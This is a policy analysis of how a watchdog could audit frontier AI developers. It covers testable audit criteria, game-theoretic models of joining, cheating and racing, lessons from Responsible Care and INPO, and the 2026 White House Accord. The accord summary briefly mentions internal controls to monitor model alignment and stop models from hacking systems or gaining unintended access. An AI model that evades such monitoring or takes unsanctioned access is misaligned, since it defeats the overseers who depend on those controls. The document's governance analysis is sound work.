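In August 2025, the European Commission's list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to satisfy the AI Act by other means.

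### Turning a promise into a criterion

An auditor could never prove that a company had broken the promise "we test our models adequately before deployment," because neither "adequately" nor "deployment" has an agreed meaning. A testable version must specify when the rule applies, what the company must do and by when, what proof it must keep, who is responsible, and when the company may do something else instead. The table shows one possible version, with invented numbers.

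| Element | Requirement | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer plans to give anyone outside the testing team access to a new or retrained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Computing records, compared with the list of models tested |
| Action | Run the watchdog's 100 hacking tasks on the exact version planned for release, and hold it back if it completes more than 20 | Whether the tested and released files are identical |
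| Deadline | Finish at least ten working days before access begins | Test logs and access logs |
| Evidence | Keep all results, settings and transcripts for five years, including failed runs | A random sample of the transcripts |
| Responsible person | A named executive signs the results and the release decision | The signature, and an interview with the executive |
| Exceptions | An urgent security fix may go out first if the developer tells the watchdog within 24 hours and finishes testing within ten days | The notice, and whether the change really was an urgent fix |

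Two competent auditors with the same records should now reach the same answer. The rule also covers what happens after a bad result, which is easy to leave out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing needs a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix deficiencies to avoid becoming "a checkbox exercise."

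This rule is meant to reveal what the model could do in the wrong hands, but a company could follow every word of it and still not find out. It might give the model one attempt at each task, without software tools, and leave in place the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The model might then complete eight tasks and pass. A determined criminal who got around the refusals, added tools and tried each task 50 times might get it to complete 45.

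Companies can make this mistake without intending to cheat. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

One fix is to require the company to test a version without the refusal training, giving it tools and repeated attempts, and to let the auditor rerun 20 randomly chosen tasks. If the auditor's success rate is more than ten percentage points higher than the company's on the same tasks, the result is void and the company has to start again. The watchdog should also keep some tasks secret so that nobody can train a model to fail them. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to protect audit criteria from gaming and to let auditors choose their own measurements.

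The repaired rule depends more on the auditor's skill, because the auditor has to decide which tools a realistic attacker would use. It also requires much deeper access to the model.

### When companies decide whether a rule applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job candidates with an automated tool to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

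The central calculation is precise enough to test. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most successful group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer cannot fail. More importantly, employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

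In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count. They called this "null compliance." Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

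In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible for the law had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since a rejected candidate has little chance of knowing that an algorithm was involved.

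A developer's policy can have the same weakness, although hiring software isn't frontier AI and a handful of large developers are much easier to keep track of than every employer in New York. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic concluded that a model was highly capable and the company's leaders judged that they had significantly redacted the public version. Giving the Trust the power to demand a review was therefore an improvement.

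A watchdog can avoid null compliance by using a trigger it can measure itself, such as computing power, and by treating a failure to file as a breach. Every developer above a certain size would have to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it didn't need one. An auditor could then check the explanations, and a false one would be a separate offence.

### Precise rules and broad principles

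The criterion in the table would quickly become outdated. A set of hacking tasks that separates dangerous models from safe ones in January may be so easy by June that every model exceeds the limit, and the rule then either blocks them all or becomes meaningless. New dangers may also appear that the tasks don't cover. Anthropic gave this as a reason for abandoning predefined tests in 2024, and later editions of its policy describe fixed lists of safeguards as "overly rigid."

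A broad principle, such as a duty to show that a model won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, would last much longer and cover dangers nobody had thought of. But it's harder to enforce. A company accused of breaking it can hire experts to say its evidence was strong, and the watchdog will have to prove otherwise. Anthropic, which prefers this kind of requirement, concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Small developers may also find principles expensive, because they can't tell in advance how much evidence will satisfy an auditor.

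It makes sense to write precise rules for things that change slowly. Whichever tests are current, a company can identify the version it tested, keep the transcripts, meet a deadline and name the person who signed. Tests change faster, so the choice of tests should follow a principle, with an up-to-date list as the minimum. The watchdog could publish its reasons whenever it accepts or rejects a company's argument. Companies would gradually learn from these decisions what the principle means, much as they learn what a vague law means from court judgments.

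### Revising rules without softening them

Someone will have to update the list every few months, and each update could weaken it. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because the company thought the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was extending its own deadline after missing it.

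Developers know the technology best, so they should be able to propose changes to the rules, but someone else should approve them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules. An AI watchdog without a government supervisor could give the decision to a panel whose members have no financial ties to the developers.

A watchdog could also keep last-minute rule changes from affecting a model by judging it against the rules in force when its testing began. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee capable of stealing a model. Anthropic argued that these insiders made little difference to the risks the standard was for. The same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. Under the watchdog's rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed the standard,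 but only for its next model.

Tighter rules could take effect within days if a new danger appeared. Looser ones would need public reasons, a period for comment and evidence that the old rule had been unnecessary or harmful. For one reporting cycle after any change, auditors could report results under both versions, much as companies restate earlier accounts when they change accounting methods. Readers would then see whether a company's results had improved because it had become safer or only because the rules had become easier to pass.

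A watchdog should still allow rules to be loosened, however. Some rules will turn out to be pointless, and developers will fight every new rule if they know that bad ones can never be removed. Anthropic's experience also suggests that an unrealistic threshold can discourage a company from admitting that its model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence shows that a test no longer measures anything useful, the panel should be able to drop it, provided that the panel keeps the underlying principle and the company still has to show by other means that the model meets that principle.

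## Whether joining pays: the incentives of rival developers

Unless a law makes membership compulsory, each developer decides for itself whether to accept a watchdog's rules. Its decision depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, offers a way to analyze it.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to join a watchdog that requires several weeks of testing before a release. The table shows one developer's payoff, in invented units that combine its profits with its own losses from accidents. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

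| | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm joins | 6 | 1 |
| Firm stays out | 7 | 3 |

If the rival joins, the firm gets 6 by joining and 7 by staying out, because staying out lets it launch first and free-ride on the rival's caution. If the rival stays out, the firm gets 3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, because it would lose customers to a faster competitor. Staying out is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore stay out and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both joined. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own decision.

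The order of these payoffs is plausible but not certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that being first isn't always an advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If launching first were worth so little that the payoff from staying out alone were only 5, a developer whose rival joined would do better to join too.

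### A benefit that only members receive

A watchdog could also offer benefits that only members can get, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts. If these benefits are worth *s*, a firm's payoff from joining is 6 + *s* when its rival joins and 1 + *s* when its rival doesn't. The payoffs from staying out are still 7 and 3. Joining is therefore the better choice against a rival that joins if *s* is more than 1, and against a rival that stays out if *s* is more than 2.

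If the benefit *s* is below 1, it is too small to change what either firm does. If it is above 2, both firms join whatever they expect of each other. Between 1 and 2, each firm joins only if it expects the other to, so both joining and both staying out are equilibria. With *s* at 1.5, for example, a firm gets 7.5 from joining and 7 from staying out if its rival joins, but 2.5 and 3 if its rival doesn't.

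How confident does a firm need to be? If it thinks the rival will join with probability *p*, joining pays on average when

*p*(6 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *s*) > 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 2 − *s*. With a benefit of 1.5, the firm needs to think the rival is more likely than not to join. With 1.2 it needs to be more than 80% sure, and with 1.9 a 10% chance is about enough.

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to identify five things that make cooperation more likely. The first is trust, which is *p* here. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a higher payoff when both cooperate (the 6), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 1), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 7), and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (the 3). They add that both trust and distrust can be self-reinforcing, because a firm that visibly trusts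 its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. A watchdog that offers members only a modest benefit might therefore gain more from one early, public commitment by a leading developer than from a slightly better insurance deal.

### Making each signature depend on the others

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Dario Amodei agreed a joint pause would be better but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

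A minimum-participation clause turns this sort of conditional willingness into a contract. The obligations bind only once a stated set of firms has joined, in this case both developers. If the rival signs, signing yields 6, while refusing yields 3 instead of 7 because the agreement never takes effect and the rival stays as fast as before. If the rival refuses, the firm gets 3 whether it signs or not. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better when the rival signs, even if *s* is zero.

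Both firms could still refuse, because a firm that is certain its rival will refuse neither gains nor loses by signing. But even a small chance that the rival will sign is enough reason to sign. This holds only if signing requires nothing of a firm until the agreement takes effect. If a firm had to hand over its test methods or postpone a launch while it waited, it would again risk being the only one to make a sacrifice.

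With more developers, the clause has to say how many must sign before the agreement takes effect. If there are four and all must sign, each firm knows that refusing would block the agreement, but the most reluctant one can demand weaker rules in exchange for signing. If three are enough, no single firm has a veto, but each would prefer to stay out while the other three slow down.

The clause also does nothing about developers it doesn't name, such as a foreign laboratory or a new company. Suppose the two members slow down and an outsider takes business worth 4 from each. Each member then gets 2, less than it would have had without the agreement. The drafters could let members leave if an outsider catches up, an escape clause similar to the one in Anthropic's old policy. But members would then have a reason to exaggerate how close outsiders were.

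### When a member keeps the rules

Once both firms have signed, the payoff of 7 becomes available again to a firm that stays in the scheme and secretly skips the tests. Suppose the watchdog catches a cheat with probability *d* and imposes a penalty worth *F*. A firm that expects its rival to comply gets 6 by complying and 7 − *dF* on average by cheating. It keeps the rules when

*dF* ≥ 1.

To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. If the watchdog catches half of all cheats, a penalty of twice the gain is enough, but if it catches one in ten, the penalty must be ten times the gain. The section "Setting the size of a sanction" covers how to turn this into an actual fine.

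A firm that expects its rival to cheat needs a stronger deterrent. Complying would leave it with 1, while cheating would bring 3 − *dF*, so *dF* must be at least 2. The thresholds of 1 and 2 are the same as for the member benefit. When *dF* is between them, each member complies only if it trusts the other to comply. Audits then help by raising the chance of catching a cheat and by letting an honest firm prove its honesty to its rival.

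A firm caught cheating could be expelled instead of fined, and would then lose its member benefit *s*. Its rival could also abandon the agreement, which would reduce the cheat's payoff from 7 to 3. If the rival did this before the cheat had profited, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating without any fine. But if the cheat apologised, the rival would be tempted to forgive it, because forgiveness would restore the rival's payoff of 6, while carrying out the threat would leave both firms with 3. A third party wouldn't face this temptation, because it loses nothing by imposing the penalty.

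The Anh Han and co-authors have studied sanctions using evolutionary game theory, in which firms tend to copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best reply. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a certain number of rounds to achieve AI supremacy in some field. In each round they can follow or skip safety precautions. Skipping them is cheaper and faster, but the more often a firm does it, the more likely it is to suffer a setback.

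*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out a firm has been careless, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Firms in this model share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless firm twice as fast as its careful rival would have two-thirds of the market, compared with half if it had also been careful. A 25% chance of exposure would cancel this advantage, leaving aside the cost of precautions, the setbacks and the final prize.

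*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) compares two ways of using sanctions. Punishing all risk-taking could make society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and sanctioning only signatories that broke it, led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considered. This is encouraging for a voluntary watchdog that can punish its members. However, in the baseline model, a setback caused by risk-taking falls on the firm that took the risk. If a frontier model could harm everyone, leaving non-signatories unsanctioned would be harder to justify.

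### The number of developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

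If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same values of *μ* and *e*:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
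|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because each has less chance of winning and so loses less by taking a risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

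Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more competitors make matters worse. In his model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all of them, but arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's cumulative danger by at least

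*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second also grows with *N* because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from. With three laboratories and Gan's chosen values, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, about 8.3% in total. Under a common rule set to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

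The three laboratories then spend half their computing power on capability research. They get from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. With two competing laboratories the risk is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%.

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the common-rule pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. Overall risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Gan also concludes that the laboratories wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to stay at the slower pace, because each would gain by speeding up again.

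Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to fit them, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller absolute reduction.

The model also raises a problem for watchdogs that check safety without limiting speed, as the White House Accord does. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing falls from 75% to 54%. The drop is limited partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, but it suggests that a firm can pass every audit and still have the same incentive to race.

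A small group of developers has practical advantages too, since each can identify its partners and notice if one breaks a promise. But they still have to negotiate and verify every deal, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that this work doesn't disappear when there are few developers. A shared watchdog could reduce it by using the same terms and inspections for everyone.

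### The size of the lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 lets the winner be completely safe. Askell and colleagues also expect a close race to make cooperation harder, because a firm that breaks the rules has a better chance of overtaking its rival.

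Whether a large lead makes a race safer depends on what the laggard can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far behind has no incentive to cut corners, because the extra risk outweighs what it could gain. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a race between two states in which the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. Similarly, in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also took their opponent's previous move into account.

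A watchdog may have to offer the leader and the laggard different things. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a constant speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. In the equilibrium where the firms restrain themselves, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research slows down or pauses, and the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up. They then advance together at the speed of safety research. A real laggard would find these terms attractive, but a real leader would have to be worried enough about disaster to give up its lead.

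### What the firms know about each other

In the table of disaster risks, more information never makes the teams safer, and with two teams it makes them much less safe. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be better off not knowing. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so they can use information to judge the race but not to enforce an agreement. The conclusion therefore may not apply to a watchdog whose findings help firms enforce one.

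*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can respond to each other's decisions. Each can stop developing permanently, and once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. During the delay, a firm that stops first makes no progress while its unsuspecting rival keeps advancing and adding to the danger, so it may prefer not to stop at all.

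Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, however, faster detection can temporarily make things worse, because each firm can wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. A watchdog could avoid this by setting the same stopping date for both.

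*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers how dangerous the race must be before firms hold back. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and always racing isn't. Between these cutoffs, restraint and always racing are both equilibria. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The three ranges resemble those for the member benefit *s*, but the incentive here is fear of disaster.

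Firms' ability to observe each other matters most between the lower and upper cutoffs. Suppose a firm can develop a model internally and its rival learns of it only at release. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this range, if the risk also has a low enough ceiling, restraint survives only when the rival finds out soon enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Below the lower cutoff, restraint fails however open the firms are, and above the upper one it can survive any delay.

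Rivals need to know whether any of them is breaking the agreement, but detailed knowledge of each other's capabilities could encourage them to race. A confidential auditor could inspect each firm's unreleased models and tell the other members only whether that firm had kept to the rules. This would work only if the members trusted the auditor and it reported quickly.

Gan considers a more radical alternative, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some findings back, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

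### When a laboratory isn't a single player

Most of these models treat each laboratory as one player that maximises its own payoff. Askell and colleagues call the assumption that companies care only about profit "clearly an abstraction", because the people who run, fund and staff companies care about the effects of their products. They think motives other than profit rarely push against responsible development, so assuming pure profit-seeking is close to assuming the worst case. They also warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can become self-fulfilling.

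Employees' concerns can change a firm's incentive to join. Suppose that engineers would leave a firm that refused, lowering its payoff by 1.5. Staying out would then yield 5.5 if the rival joined and 1.5 if it didn't, while joining would yield 6 and 1, respectively. This has the same effect on incentives as a member benefit of 1.5, and each firm would join if it thought the other was more likely than not to join.

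But Askell and colleagues may be too optimistic about the other motives. A founder who believes that his company is the most careful may want it to win for the public's sake. He would see a rival's victory as a disaster and be more willing to take risks to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues call this view of a rival's victory high enmity.

Simulations can't easily show how real decision-makers would behave. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a game in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development but increases the chance of losing everything. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

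The compliance condition also has to hold for the person within the company who makes the decision. If a breach gains the company 1 and the expected penalty is 2, the company should comply. But the product manager who decides might receive a bonus for launching on time and expect to have another job before the auditors arrive. Doubling the company's fine would hardly change her incentives, but making her sign for the tests and repay the bonus after a breach would.

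Askell and colleagues note that a company can fail to cooperate without intending to, because it didn't foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. A larger penalty won't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, but an early audit might catch it.

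## What has brought competitors into shared regimes

Competing companies have sometimes accepted common safety rules, usually after an accident at one of them damaged the reputation of them all. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators both did so though no law required it, and researchers have had decades to study the results. AI developers have had a voluntary accord since September 2026, and the largest will soon face mandatory audits in Illinois.

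### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little about its reputation on its own.

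The chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made every member adopt it. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Members of Responsible Care gave up very little. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to members that fell behind a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently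 ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so and had offered slow members help instead.

Responsible Care might still have worked, because executives don't like to look bad in front of their peers and companies that meet regularly can learn from each other. King and Lenox tested this using a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

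Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mostly made chemicals were the most likely to join. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look like everyone else. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

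The gap between members and non-members in the last result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that allows for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that hadn't joined.

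Later research on pollution was also unfavourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins. It found that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1%. However, the same researchers' *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covers 2,963 plants over the same years, found that membership made accidents less likely. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI scheme might be better at preventing thefts of a developer's models than at preventing harm to the public.

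In 2002 the trade association answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required every member to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

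These results weaken the case for repairing a weak voluntary scheme by adding auditors. Certification may have produced an improvement too small to show up in the data, but the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one without cutting its emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. We can't tell how much of that reduction is due to the audits without figures for similar companies outside the programme.

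### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the plant's operator and the federal regulator, and called on the industry to set its own standards of excellence. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined.

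*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of INPO, describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to nuclear executives' belief that another disaster at any plant would seriously damage the whole industry, which gave each company a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors.

About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other electricity companies. It gives the plant a confidential rating, and once a year the chief executives meet in private to see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive at the bottom of the list has to face peers whose businesses he could ruin. The nuclear operators gave up much more than the chemical companies did, because they let outsiders inspect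 their control rooms and tell them how to run their plants.

Financial incentives reinforced the peer pressure. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator in the country to help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

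INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine an operator, shut down its reactors or revoke its licence. The NRC also keeps full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it can go to the NRC if a company won't listen. King and Lenox, who quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," report that INPO had done this twice and that in one of the cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

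The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could do and how slowly it could work. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found clear evidence of declining performance and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. INPO pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for more than two years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

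Philadelphia Electric drew up a recovery plan, but early in 1988 INPO told the company that the plan was inadequate because the main problem lay with senior management. Soon afterwards the company's president resigned and its chairman announced he would retire early. The plant restarted in 1989.

INPO had found the problem long before the shutdown, but the reactors kept running until the NRC stopped them. Once the plant was closed and losing money, INPO's opinion of the management carried far more weight than it had in 1984. A watchdog over AI developers would probably need similar regulatory backing to deal with a company that ignored its reports.

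An AI watchdog would also lack one of INPO's advantages. In the 1980s most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so a company that lent its best engineers to a badly run plant lost no customers. Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers and staff, and neither would want the other's engineers looking through its unreleased models. The watchdog would therefore need inspectors who don't work for any developer. It would then lose some of the peer pressure, unless the heads of the companies also met to compare their safety work.

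### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

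The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
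2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The layers are sensible, but the companies' commitment to them is weaker than it looks. The text says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief. The text does go beyond opinion at the end, where it says that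 each company is committed to the controls and audits, but it leaves the companies to decide what the controls are. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Luiza Jarovsky, an expert in AI governance, who notes that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them.

The accord also sets no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies promise only to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

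The meeting on 3 December made the accord more specific. According to the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor their models. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first compliance review by a board committee by then.

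These dates help because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. A good auditor could use that month to get vague requirements removed, though a less assertive one may accept whatever the company writes. As of 4 December no deadline has passed, so no signatory has missed one.

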